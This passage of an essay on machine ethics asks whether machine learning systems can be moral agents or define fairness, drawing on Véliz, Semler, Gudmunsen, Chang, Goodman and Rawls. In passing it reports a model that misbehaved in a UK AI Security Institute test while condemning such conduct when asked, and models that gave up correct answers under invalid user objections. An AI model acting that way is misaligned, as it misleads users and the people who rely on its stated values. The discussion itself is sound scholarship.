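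Scoring a machine against public opinion does not establish whether its moral judgements are correct. In the Moral Machine experiment, visitors to a website chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car that scored well against their choices would match the average visitor, and its manufacturer might advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the score would not show this unless there are moral facts and the visitors' opinions track them. Engineers who build moral benchmarks have usually assumed, without noticing, that such facts exist, a view called moral realism.

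A further argument, which does not depend on whether moral facts exist, is that no set of test questions can cover the long tail of rare situations in the world. A chess program can at worst lose the game when it meets an unfamiliar position, but a self-driving vehicle could kill someone in an unfamiliar situation. The argument's proponents recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

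The long-tail argument seems to prove too much, because it would also count against driving tests. A driving test covers a few streets on one afternoon, and examiners still learn something from it about how the candidate will drive elsewhere. A benchmark could be useful in the same way as long as nobody mistook it for a guarantee. The argument from realism is harder to answer, and some researchers who test models accept its conclusion that no universal benchmark could measure how ethical a system is. Hubbard and colleagues, who are among them, propose certifying separate abilities with badges, so that an institution could require certain badges before using a system for a given purpose.

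Snoswell and colleagues also abandon correct answers as a standard, except in extreme cases. They would instead expect a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of each other. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Testing for consistency requires no theory of moral truth, though someone has to decide which cases are alike. Deciding which verdicts are acceptable does take a moral judgement. LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly reply that this tests conformity to the examiners' values. An examiner who stated those values openly could agree and still find the test worth running.

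If LaCroix and Luccioni are right, neither side of the dispute about step 2 can rely on test scores, because without correct answers no score can prove that a machine judges well or badly. The same would be true of people, though nobody has benchmarked them for ethics. Tests are most reliable for verdicts that almost nobody disputes, such as Delphi's on the nuclear bomb. The firm's choice between error rates and selection rates is much more disputed, and the managers could not mark the model's answer without first taking a side.

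## What moral agency requires and whether machine learning systems have it

Step 3 of the argument is that machine learning systems are not moral agents. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a model that scores résumés. It is less obvious for a language model that explains its advice, answers objections and books interviews, and the answer depends heavily on what moral agency requires.

Semler (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, lists eight things philosophers have meant by "moral agent". Some mean a being with moral obligations, some a being that deserves praise and blame, and others a being that handles moral matters competently. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who lands on Earth and speaks English but whose inner workings scientists don't understand. People would want to know whether TJ was a moral agent before letting TJ move freely in society.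 Their intuitions would probably conflict, so they would need a list of conditions for moral agency. They would also have to decide whether it mattered what TJ's brain was made of, even if it turned out to be gummy worms.

Most proposals draw on five conditions for moral agency. *Autonomy* is governing oneself, though engineers use the word for anything that runs unattended. *Response to moral reasons* means noticing what matters morally, treating it as counting for or against an action, and acting accordingly. *Moral understanding* means grasping why those reasons count. *Sentience* is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. *Fitness to be held responsible* means it makes sense to praise or blame the being for what it does.

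In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) requires all five conditions. Gudmunsen (2023) drops sentience in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a Leeds doctoral thesis. Semler drops it too, although Véliz was one of her supervisors. Semler distinguishes a lesser and a full kind of moral agency, and her entries in the table are for the full kind. Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed a much shorter list.

| Condition | Who requires it | Who does not |
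|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Véliz; Gudmunsen; Floridi and Sanders, in the engineers' sense | Semler, as a separate condition |
| Response to moral reasons | Véliz; Gudmunsen; Semler | Floridi and Sanders |
| Moral understanding | Véliz; Semler | Gudmunsen, as a separate condition; Floridi and Sanders |
| Sentience | Véliz | Gudmunsen; Semler; Floridi and Sanders |
| Fitness to be held responsible | Véliz; Gudmunsen; Semler | Floridi and Sanders |

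Other philosophers would add requirements to the list. According to Semler's survey of the field, Rodogno requires moral emotions, Himma requires mental states, and Graff requires a sensitivity to moral detail that comes from sharing a way of life. Much of this continues an old disagreement between followers of Kant, who base moral agency on reason, and followers of Hume, who base it on feeling.

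### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders describe a "mind-less morality", in which a system counts as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and if its actions can cause moral good or evil. An interactive system affects its surroundings and reacts to them. An autonomous one can change its own state without an immediate prompt, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which it responds. Whether a system has these features depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its details an observer considers.

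An email filter that learns from its users' corrections, updates itself overnight, and one day deletes somebody's job offer seems to meet every condition. The firm's résumé model would fail on adaptability if the engineers froze its weights after training, but it would probably pass if they let it keep learning from each round of hiring.

Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito define an artificial agent by the same three features, which is why they count their killing drone as a moral agent. If those features are enough for moral agency, step 3 is false of many programs. But then moral agency would not qualify a system to define fairness, since the email filter would be a moral agent and nobody would consult it about fairness.

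The usual objection is that this account separates agency from responsibility. According to Véliz, Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent is accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of that act, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as beliefs and aims. They accuse their critics of confusing identifying a moral agent with evaluating it. Véliz replies that morality consists of evaluation. She points out that hurricanes also cause harm without being moral agents, and argues that calling something the source of a *moral* action already makes it a proper target for praise or blame.

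Her reply goes a little too far, because people do sometimes separate the two. Parents tell a toddler who bites his sister that he should not have done it, without holding him fully responsible. But "should not" does not apply to the email filter, which has no concept of a rule against losing other people's job offers. Semler calls accounts like this one revisionist and complains that they seldom explain why the concept of moral agency needs revising. She borrows a remark from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, that learning to climb taller trees does not bring anyone closer to the moon.

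### Creatures that behave well and feel nothing

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Her moral zombie gives to charity, breaks promises and apologises convincingly, but it has never felt pity or guilt. She thinks people can conceive of this creature, but not as a moral agent. Algorithms resemble it in a limited way, since they help hire, dismiss and jail people without feeling anything.

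Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A moral agent must be autonomous and accountable.
2. Both require a response to moral reasons, and so an understanding of those reasons.
3. Only a being that has experienced pleasure and pain can have that understanding.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

For the first premise, Véliz considers eight senses of "autonomy" collected by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and keeps two, self-government and responsiveness to reasons. Véliz rejects getting by without help, because tornadoes do that and are not moral agents, and authenticity, because a person who copies everyone around her is still a moral agent. Accountability means that others can demand an answer from the agent. When an algorithm wrongs people, they demand an answer from whoever built or used it.

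Véliz's main example for the second premise is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges. It searches the poorest postal codes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software does not wonder whether it should prey on them, and it cannot resign. Véliz writes that nobody can *persuade* an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. That was true of nearly all the software in use in 2021, but it is less clearly true of language models. A user can type an objection and get a different answer, and a model may refuse to write the colleges' advertisements. A different answer does not by itself show that the model responded to the objection *as a reason*.

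Véliz admits that she cannot prove the fourth premise, just as she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms are sentient, which is reasonable for the college software.

### From feeling to understanding

Premise 3 is the most contested. Véliz supports it with the example of a woman who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. Véliz argues that if the zombie moves but has never felt pain, it is unclear that it moved for the reason the woman gave. People test their plans in what Véliz calls an "internal moral lab", where they flinch when they imagine hurting someone and smile when they imagine pleasing someone. In a system that feels nothing, "values" are only items on a list with numbers attached.

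Véliz accepts that people can understand a pain they have never had by extrapolating from pain they have felt. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is like in general. The dispute is about whether anyone could understand pain without having felt anything.

Semler thinks this is possible. Somebody who has never lost a friend or relative still has the concept of grief. Somebody who has been sad does not understand depression just by imagining more sadness, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion. People who have never fled anywhere can also grasp why it matters that someone is a refugee. In Semler's view, the understanding in these cases does not come from extrapolating from one's own feelings.

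The examples support Semler only up to a point, because everyone in them has felt something. A person who learns about depression by listening may need to have suffered a little to make sense of what she hears. No human case could remove this doubt, so the argument has to return to the zombie. By definition, a zombie would explain why standing on people's feet is wrong, treat an accident differently from spite, and be more careful next time. Semler accepts that zombies would be moral agents, and Véliz does not. The thought experiment illustrates their disagreement but does little to settle it, because whether people count the zombie as a moral agent depends on whether they think that responding to a reason requires feeling it or is only a matter of how one reasons and acts.

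Véliz also appeals to Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. But a popular modern version of Hume's view defines desires as states that combine with beliefs to produce action. Semler gives the example of a teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard. She has this desire even if it doesn't feel like anything to her. If this is right, Hume's point shows that a moral agent needs desires, but not that it needs to feel them.

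Gudmunsen gives a different argument against requiring consciousness for moral agency. People are good at recognising moral agents, yet they never first establish that anyone is conscious. One could reply that people do know that other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to determine. This restriction seems to weaken the argument, because people learned to recognise moral agents among other humans, and their experience with non-humans is mostly of judging that they are not moral agents.

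On one reading, Véliz's claim can be tested. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes machines that can identify ethical problems and work out solutions from "full" ethical agents, which also have consciousness and free will. Véliz says the two categories coincide, because nothing without sentience can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. But in experiments by Kilov and colleagues, some language models identified the morally relevant features of a case about as well as laypeople. Unless those models were sentient, identifying ethical problems does not require sentience. Véliz could say that an adequate *response* involves caring about the problem, but then no test of performance could count against her claim.

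Her premise is also less plausible for fairness than for cruelty. A firm that uses a biased model to reject an applicant treats her unfairly even if she never finds out and feels no pain. Semler lists freedom and equality among the concepts that a being could grasp without any associated feeling. Véliz could reply that fairness in hiring matters only because jobs matter to creatures who can suffer and flourish. That may be true, but a system might only need to know *that* jobs matter to people, and how much, to compare two error rates.

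### Proxies and excuses

Véliz considers the objection that a system which behaved exactly like a moral agent would be one. She doubts that engineers will ever build such a system, because instructions are only proxies for moral reasons. A program instructed not to make anyone cry would not vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but they would never finish adding exceptions. This is a good argument against hand-written rules, but a weaker one against systems that learn from examples, such as Delphi.

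She worries more that people who build harmful systems will escape blame if everyone treats the systems as the culprits. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes how this could happen when someone thinks a navigation system or diagnostic tool is really making the decision. That person may feel less responsible for the outcome and check the advice less carefully.

That is a reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it is not evidence for step 3, because whether a system is a moral agent does not depend on who would exploit the answer. The excuse also works poorly among humans, since a company can be answerable for what its employees do even though they are all moral agents.

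### Having a designer

Gudmunsen thinks machines could be moral agents, but that ordinary ones are not, because they cannot respond to moral reasons and be autonomous at the same time. Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine, which applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations, and argues that it responds to moral reasons just as people do. But it defers to the people in the database for all its moral views, and a being that always defers is neither autonomous nor responsible. Delphi is fairly close to such a machine.

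Humans also get most of their moral views from others, so Gudmunsen needs a way to tell learning from deferring. The proposed test is based on the agent's history. An agent is autonomous only if no other agent is the causal source of its actions. Philosophers have long discussed cases in which a manipulator implants someone's desires, and many conclude that the victim is not responsible for acting on them. According to Gudmunsen, many designed systems are in a similar position, with the designer as the manipulator.

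A designer could avoid this by leaving the important work to a process that is not an agent, such as chance or evolution. Gudmunsen therefore recommends evolving moral agents from artificial life, simulated organisms that change over generations, with as little interference from their makers as possible. Gudmunsen acknowledges that this would be difficult. Bees respond to some moral reasons in a rudimentary way, but only one species on Earth has evolved the concepts needed to do so adequately.

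It is not obvious why a motive produced by blind evolution should be more one's own than a motive chosen by a designer. The test is also inconclusive for neural networks. Engineers choose the data and the objective, but nobody chooses the individual weights, and the result often surprises the engineers.

Under Gudmunsen's test, every intervention by Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito's ethicists makes people more clearly the source of what a system does, so the best-educated algorithm would be among the furthest from moral agency. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito may not mind, since they want people to define what is ethical, but this fits badly with their hope that systems will one day reinforce their own ethical conduct.

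### Acting wrongly without being to blame

Semler divides moral agents into two kinds. A *deontic* moral agent can act wrongly, which requires being able to act intentionally and having some moral concepts. A *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame, which requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons as well. Her example of the first kind is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a cognitive impairment who unintentionally kills animals and finally a person. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but he is not morally responsible. Like Floridi and Sanders, Semler separates agency from responsibility, but Lennie has intentions and an idea of wrongdoing, which the email filter lacks.

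The distinction affects what a defender of step 3 has to prove. If only responsible moral agents can make moral decisions, the four-year-old who objects to her brother's bigger slice has not made one. If deontic agency is enough, she probably has, and the defender must then show that machines lack intentions or moral concepts, which is harder than showing that nobody can sensibly blame them.

Semler argues that current systems are not even deontic moral agents. She grants that language models can tell breaches of morality from breaches of convention, which she suggests as a useful test for having moral concepts, but she argues that they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She reaches this conclusion under two theories of mind, one that requires internal representations of the right kind and another, interpretivism, that requires only suitable patterns of behaviour. Smolin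 and Wilder later found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. This challenges Semler's interpretivist argument, because interpretivists attribute mental states roughly when doing so helps explain and predict behaviour. Interpretivists would still need similar evidence about desires and intentions.

Semler also explains why a machine's lack of moral agency would matter even if its answers were excellent. Camilla, an executive, must dismiss one of two employees and has no time to decide which. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the system would both reach the decision Camilla would have reached and could give her good reasons for it. She still thinks it wrong to use the system when the moral stakes are high, because it would turn what should be a moral action into mere behaviour.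 Since Semler assumes that the machine can find the right answer, her objection must be to its role. Her example therefore supports step 2 only as a claim about entitlement, not about ability.

### How language models measure up

Semler's evidence about language models ends in 2024, with systems such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. She cites experiments in which models multiplied short numbers almost perfectly but failed completely on longer ones, and others in which models could not combine two facts that they could state separately. Developers have since made models far better at long chains of reasoning, so these failures are now weak evidence.

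Semler's argument about motives does not depend on such failures. A man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him has a reason, but not a moral one. Semler thinks all of ChatGPT's reasons are like this. It declines to produce racist text because human raters gave such text low scores during training.

This argument seems to confuse the cause of a disposition with the reason for an action. Parents evolved to love their children because that love helped to spread genes, but a father who gets up at night to feed a baby is not thinking about his genes. Rewards in training may likewise explain why a model refuses racist requests, even if the model is not aiming at reward when it refuses. In ordinary use, it usually receives none. Semler compares models with children, who first learn from scolding and praise and, she says, later acquire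 the capacity to reflect critically on moral principles. The better question is whether models acquire that capacity too, which the fact that they learned from rewards does not settle.

An article from the Prindle Institute raises the related doubt that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, may be able to model moral judgement without exercising it. The article cites Aristotle's remark that someone may produce a grammatical sentence by chance or with another person's help, but a grammarian produces it from knowledge of grammar. But language models write grammatical sentences about subjects that nobody has written about before, which chance cannot explain. If reliable performance in new cases is good evidence of grammatical knowledge, it should also be some evidence of moral knowledge.

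Semler takes her account of moral understanding from her other supervisor, Alison Hills. To understand why something is wrong, a person must be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the verdict and the reasons in similar but different cases. Current models can clearly do the first two. The brittleness described earlier casts doubt on the third, as does an experiment Semler cites in which models gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections. A system that yields to bad arguments as readily as to good ones is responding to pressure. Researchers can test newer models for all of this, but not for the felt understanding that Véliz requires, because a model with it might give the same answers as one without it.

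The evidence on responsiveness to moral reasons is mixed. Semler requires a system to notice moral considerations whatever task it is doing. If a user asks for computer code, it should notice that the user means to break into a website. MedEthEx, an early system for medical dilemmas, fell far short because it weighed only three considerations, which people had to type in. Language models notice many more. But noticing must also change what a system does, and the model that misbehaved in the UK AI Security Institute's test often condemned such conduct when asked. This shows that good answers are not enough to establish that a model meets the condition. One such case does not prove that a model is incapable of meeting it, since people also do what they know to be wrong.

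Whether a machine learning system is autonomous depends on the definition. Agents built on language models can work for long periods without prompting and change course as they go. If they also store what they learn for later tasks, they meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Whether an agent is autonomous in Gudmunsen's sense depends on its history, and most would not qualify while their developers remain the source of what they do.

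Nobody can yet test a language model for sentience with any confidence. Its training text is full of descriptions of pain and joy, so it would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. This also makes it uncertain whether a model is fit to be held responsible. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be mere theatre, because an entity that feels and values nothing cannot suffer a loss of freedom. This argument is persuasive if models feel nothing, but it makes responsibility depend on sentience, which is the hardest condition to check.

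On current evidence, step 3 is true under Véliz's definition if language models are not sentient, and false of many systems under Floridi and Sanders's definition. Under Semler's definition, it is probably still true of full moral agency, but her argument against the lesser kind looks weaker than it did in 2024.

### Fair only by analogy

In *The man behind the curtain*, Korecki, Köstner and colleagues (2024) argue that algorithms themselves cannot be fair or unfair in the proper sense of "fair", because they do not meet its criteria, which concern agency and norms. They distinguish this sense from secondary senses that people derive from it by analogy.

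Words often apply properly to one thing and, by extension, to others related to it. Aristotle's example was "healthy", which applies properly to a living body. A diet is called healthy because it keeps a body healthy, and a complexion because it is a sign of health, but neither has health of its own. Similarly, someone might call a hiring model unfair because its designers were careless about whom it would harm, or because the firm uses it to treat applicants unfairly. Korecki and colleagues examine where this derived unfairness comes from and who is responsible for it, and they suggest that giving users more control would ease some of the difficulties.

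Narayanan has a similar doubt, but for a different reason. He would presumably still look for unfairness in the organisation that uses the software even if the software were a moral agent. In Korecki and colleagues' view, a machine that became an agent in the relevant sense could itself be unfair.

Even if Korecki and colleagues are right, a machine might still be able to say what is fair, because being fair or unfair is different from knowing what fairness requires, and neither guarantees the other. A nutrition textbook can correctly describe a healthy diet, although it cannot itself be well or ill. Conversely, a manager who favours his friends is unfair in the fullest sense, even if he has never thought about fairness.

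The inference would need another premise, perhaps that only someone subject to a standard can work out what it should be. That premise looks false, since the officials who write football's offside rule cannot be offside while writing it. A critic will correctly point out that these officials are moral agents and that people wrote the nutrition textbook too, but these points concern where a standard comes from, not whether the thing stating the standard can be fair.

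## Whether a definition of fairness can come from something that is not a moral agent

Even if machine learning systems are not moral agents, step 4, that they cannot define fairness, still depends on step 2. As a claim about ability, step 2 has had little support so far. A defence of step 4 must identify some part of defining fairness that only a moral agent can do. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) builds on Ruth Chang's theory of hard choices to suggest that this part is commitment.

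### Apple pie and lemon sorbet

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, imagines a diner who can have apple pie or lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better to her right now. She tries both, and neither tastes better. To test whether they taste equally good, she adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the pie with cream would now taste better than the sorbet. But she may still find that neither tastes better. In that case, the plain pie was neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

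No scoring system can reproduce the diner's judgements. Let u be a score for tastiness, higher for whichever dessert tastes better and equal when neither does. Then u(pie) = u(sorbet) = u(pie with cream), so the two pies have the same score. But the pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie, so its score must be higher.

Chang concludes that the two desserts are on a par, which is a fourth way for things to compare. Options are on a par when they differ a lot in quality but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other well written but only repeating the lectures. Chang rejects three other explanations of why such choices are hard. Ignorance cannot explain the diner's difficulty, because she is the authority on what tastes good to her. The lack of a common unit of measurement cannot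 explain it either, because anyone can say that a lifetime's achievement is worth more than a slice of pie, even though no unit measures both. Finally, Chang thinks that if the options could not be compared at all, nobody could choose between them rationally, yet people seem to do so when they choose a career.

When options are on a par, a person's reasons for choosing one over the other "run out". Chang thinks people can then create a new reason by committing to an option. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her a new reason to become a philosopher. She can also drift, for example into law school because it is the easiest path or will please her parents.

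### Goodman's argument

Goodman applies this theory to a program that recommends job candidates and is meant to be fair to both sexes. Some people think fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, while others care more about outcomes. He calls fairness an essentially contested concept, W. B. Gallie's term for a concept that people have genuine disputes about, which rest on respectable arguments but which no argument can settle. He adds that researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness and that the main ones conflict. From this he concludes that certain conceptions of fairness are on a par.

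If they are, then no fact about the applicants or about fairness favours one conception over another. Somebody has to commit to one, and Goodman thinks only people can do this, because they are moral agents. Engineers can then build the chosen conception into a system. He also argues that machine learning cannot represent the problem, because a training objective is a single number, and one number can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another. He concludes that delegating such decisions to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

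On this argument, more data or intelligence would not help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has proposed that machines learn what people value by observing their choices. Goodman objects that a diner's choice of the pie over the sorbet does not show that she thinks the pie at least as good, because she may consider them on a par. Similarly, a system that studied the managers' past shortlists could not recover a ranking of fairness metrics that the managers never had. Step 4 would then be true even of a machine far more intelligent than its makers.

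### Are the conceptions on a par?

Two conceptions of fairness can conflict without being on a par, just as two applicants can compete for the same job when one is the better candidate. If Brian Hedden is right that calibration is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, the rival measures are mistaken. Different conceptions may also suit different situations, such as job interviews and bail hearings, so a choice that seems hard in the abstract may be easy in a particular case.

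Goodman could make a better case for parity by holding the context fixed and applying Chang's test. Suppose the firm's managers cannot decide whether equal selection rates or equal error rates would be fairer for their shortlist. The engineers then find a way to equalise selection rates while turning away one fewer suitable applicant. If the managers had considered the two policies exactly equally fair, this improvement should lead them to choose equal selection rates. It probably wouldn't, so they probably did not consider the policies equally fair.

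That result is consistent with parity, but also with ignorance. A hiker who cannot tell which of two distant peaks is higher will still be unsure after learning that one is a metre higher than she thought. Chang could exclude ignorance in the dessert example because the diner is the authority on her own taste. No manager has such authority over what is fair to others. Chang replies that even without such authority, people can be practically certain that neither option is better. She adds that this certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, and applicants have a good deal at stake in hiring.

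Parity is controversial. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that one of Chang's central arguments for it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The ancient puzzle of the heap relies on vagueness in a similar way. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

Goodman's argument requires the options to be on a par, not just difficult to choose between. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that tossing a coin is permissible when people are uncertain which option is better, when the options cannot be compared, or when the relevant concept is vague. She thinks a coin toss is the wrong way to choose only when options are on a par. If the managers' difficulty comes from ignorance or from the vagueness of "fair", a machine could choose as acceptably as they could.

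### Systems that maximise a single number

Goodman's claim about single numbers is true of many systems. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which typically adds up weighted penalties related to safety, comfort, progress and energy use for each possible path, then takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement. A car that works this way can never treat two paths as on a par.

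But a program can return a set of options instead of a single answer. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded the deaths, travel distances and regional differences in access that each produced. They identified the Pareto optimal policies, those for which no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on another, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

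This is closer to how a careful adviser would handle a hard choice, but it does not detect parity. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be Pareto optimal, since only one provides cake, though nobody finds that choice hard. Exactly equal options can also end up in the same set.

Wang sketches a system that might do better, with several scorers that each use slightly different but permissible weights. It would rank one option above another only if every scorer did. Suppose the firm rates each of two policies out of ten on how nearly it equalises selection rates and error rates.

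| | Selection rates | Error rates | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Policy Q | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Policy P, slightly improved | 9.5 | 4 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

The scorer that gives more weight to selection rates ranks P above Q, and the one that gives more weight to error rates ranks Q above P, so the system reports a hard choice. If the firm improves P slightly, the scorers still rank it and Q in opposite orders, just as adding whipped cream did not settle the choice of dessert, but both rank the improved P above the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that parity will be especially difficult for robots because it is not transitive, meaning that two things can each be on a par with a third but not with each other. The table has this structure, although every scorer in it uses single numbers.

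Wang offers this only as a concept, without testing whether it is practical, and people would still have to decide which weights are permissible. But it weakens Goodman's claim that machine learning cannot represent parity. Chang thinks designers should build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human when they meet one. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project she leads on this. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she thinks ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that values compare only as better, worse or equal, so she regards the omission of parity as a flaw in people's theories as well as in their machines.

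Language models pose a further difficulty for Goodman. Pre-training reduces a single number, the model's error in predicting text, but that does not limit what the text can describe. A model can write that two policies are on a par and explain why. Wang doubts that such a model is weighing anything, and thinks it is playing the role of someone who is. Even so, its answer could be correct. If two conceptions of fairness are on a par, the right answer to "which is fairer?" is "neither", and a system can give that answer without committing to anything. People would still have to choose between the two conceptions, but they could learn from a machine that they face this choice.

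### Commitment

A language model can also pick one of the conceptions and argue for it, but whether that could ever amount to commitment is disputed. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that machines can never make commitments of this kind. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that fully autonomous robots lack the power to create reasons in this way.

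Wang illustrates the difficulty with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If he had thought it through and joined, he would have changed what he cared about most, and the choice would have had a significance that a coin toss lacks. To resolve a hard choice in this way, a machine would have to change its own objectives. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes. Wang is also unsure that anyone should want a machine with more freedom than that, because it might adopt objectives that conflict with ours.

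It would be hard to establish whether a model had committed itself, partly because of what Chang means by commitment. She says it is not a belief, desire, intention, plan or promise. It does not need anyone else's recognition, and a person can withdraw it a moment later. A model's failure to keep to its choice would therefore not prove that it had never committed, nor would a signature on a policy prove that the director had.

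People often choose without committing. A firm might adopt equal selection rates as its working definition of fairness because its lawyers are used to them, without anyone committing to that definition. Goodman thinks this kind of drifting is dangerous when the moral stakes are high. He mentions the main character of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder, and Hannah Arendt's remarks about people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. But Chang considers drifting as rational as committing, since neither of the available options is worse than the other. On her account, a firm can rationally choose a definition of fairness without committing to it. Commitment would matter only if the firm also needed someone to stand behind the definition.

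A more serious problem is that commitments, as Chang describes them, create reasons for the person who makes them. In the Oxford write-up, someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, which is plausible because it is her life. If the director commits to equal error rates, she may give herself a reason to use them, but it is hard to see how this would make them fairer to the applicants. An applicant who asks why she was rejected will not be satisfied to hear that the director committed to the rule. Goodman would have to explain why one person's commitment should settle what is fair to others, and the director's moral agency does not explain it, because the applicants are moral agents too.

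### Thermometers and competent judges

A machine might find a correct account of fairness without being a moral agent, just as a thermometer can measure heat without having to be hot. The machine would need a connection to fairness as reliable as the thermometer's connection to temperature. Thermometer makers can check that connection at fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water, but fairness has no such fixed points. The nearest equivalent is a set of cases about which careful people are sure.

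John Rawls proposed a method based on such cases in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). It begins with competent judges, who have at least normal intelligence, know the facts, listen to reasons, are aware of their own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls does not define these judges by their moral principles, because he later wants to support principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them. Defining the judges by those principles would make the argument circular.

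Only some of the competent judges' verdicts count. The case must be a real conflict of interests, and everyone involved must have had a chance to speak. The judge must have nothing to gain or lose, feel certain of the verdict and reach it without deliberately applying an ethical theory. Other competent judges must also reach the same verdict in similar cases. Somebody then looks for an *explication*, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case.

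Rawls sets requirements for the judges, their verdicts and the principles, but none for whoever looks for the principles. He says that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery", meaning that he knew of no recipe for finding principles, but this does not rule out a machine finding them. A machine would have more trouble qualifying as a judge, since Rawls expects judges to know human interests partly from their own lives. He lets judges imagine the interests they have not experienced, because nobody can experience them all.

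Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of this procedure, but Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, while Delphi's training data consist largely of verdicts on brief descriptions of imagined situations. Rawls also wanted principles that an ordinary person could state and apply, whereas Delphi has 11 billion adjustable numbers and returns only verdicts. A language model could at least propose principles in plain English for the judges to examine.

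### Two principles that fit the same verdicts

Suppose a panel of competent judges has examined three of the firm's past shortlists. Each time, 100 people applied from group A and 100 from group B, and everyone the firm selected was suited to the job. A program searches for a principle that reproduces the panel's verdicts and finds two. The *selection principle* is demographic parity, and the *suitability principle* requires the firm to select the same share of suited applicants from each group.

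| Shortlist | Suited (A, B) | Selected (A, B) | Share of all applicants selected | Share of suited applicants selected | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 40 | 20, 20 | 20%, 20% | 50%, 50% | Fair |
| 2 | 40, 40 | 30, 10 | 30%, 10% | 75%, 25% | Unfair |
| 3 | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 10%, 10% | 50%, 50% | Fair |
| New | 50, 20 | 25, 10 | 25%, 10% | 50%, 50% | None yet |

Both principles match all three verdicts. Rawls prefers explications with fewer principles, but that does not help choose between these because each has only one. The new shortlist is unfair by the selection principle but fair by the suitability principle.

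The program could collect more verdicts, but a finite number of verdicts always leaves some possible cases undecided. Ten further cases could be marked fair or unfair in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all consistent with the panel's verdicts so far. A preference for simple principles would eliminate most of these, but the example shows that more than one may remain.

The program could also have a built-in tie-breaker, such as choosing the principle that needs less information. It would then choose the selection principle, which can be applied without knowing who is suited. This would be convenient for the firm, but that has no bearing on whether the shortlist is fair.

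Rawls would return the question to the judges. In his view, principles gain support if competent judges come to accept them after open discussion and if they resolve new and difficult cases to the judges' satisfaction. They gain further support if judges who find that a principle conflicts with one of their verdicts conclude that the verdict was mistaken. These tests all depend on how the judges respond. The program could still help by detecting that its two principles disagree about the new shortlist and presenting that case to the panel first. Srivastava and colleagues' program selected its questions in much the same way, and it did not need to be a moral agent to do so.

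### Has the moral choice only moved?

A critic can object that people made the moral choices before the program started. Someone picked three shortlists in which the two groups had equal numbers of suited applicants, so the verdicts could not distinguish between the principles. Someone also picked the judges, and a panel that distrusted the firm's appraisal scores might have rejected its figures for who was suited. If the program has a tie-breaker, whoever wrote it decided the new case.

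A popular approach in AI research avoids choosing a moral theory by combining many people's preferences or judgements. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this only relocates the moral decision, because somebody still has to decide whose views count and how to record, weigh and combine them.

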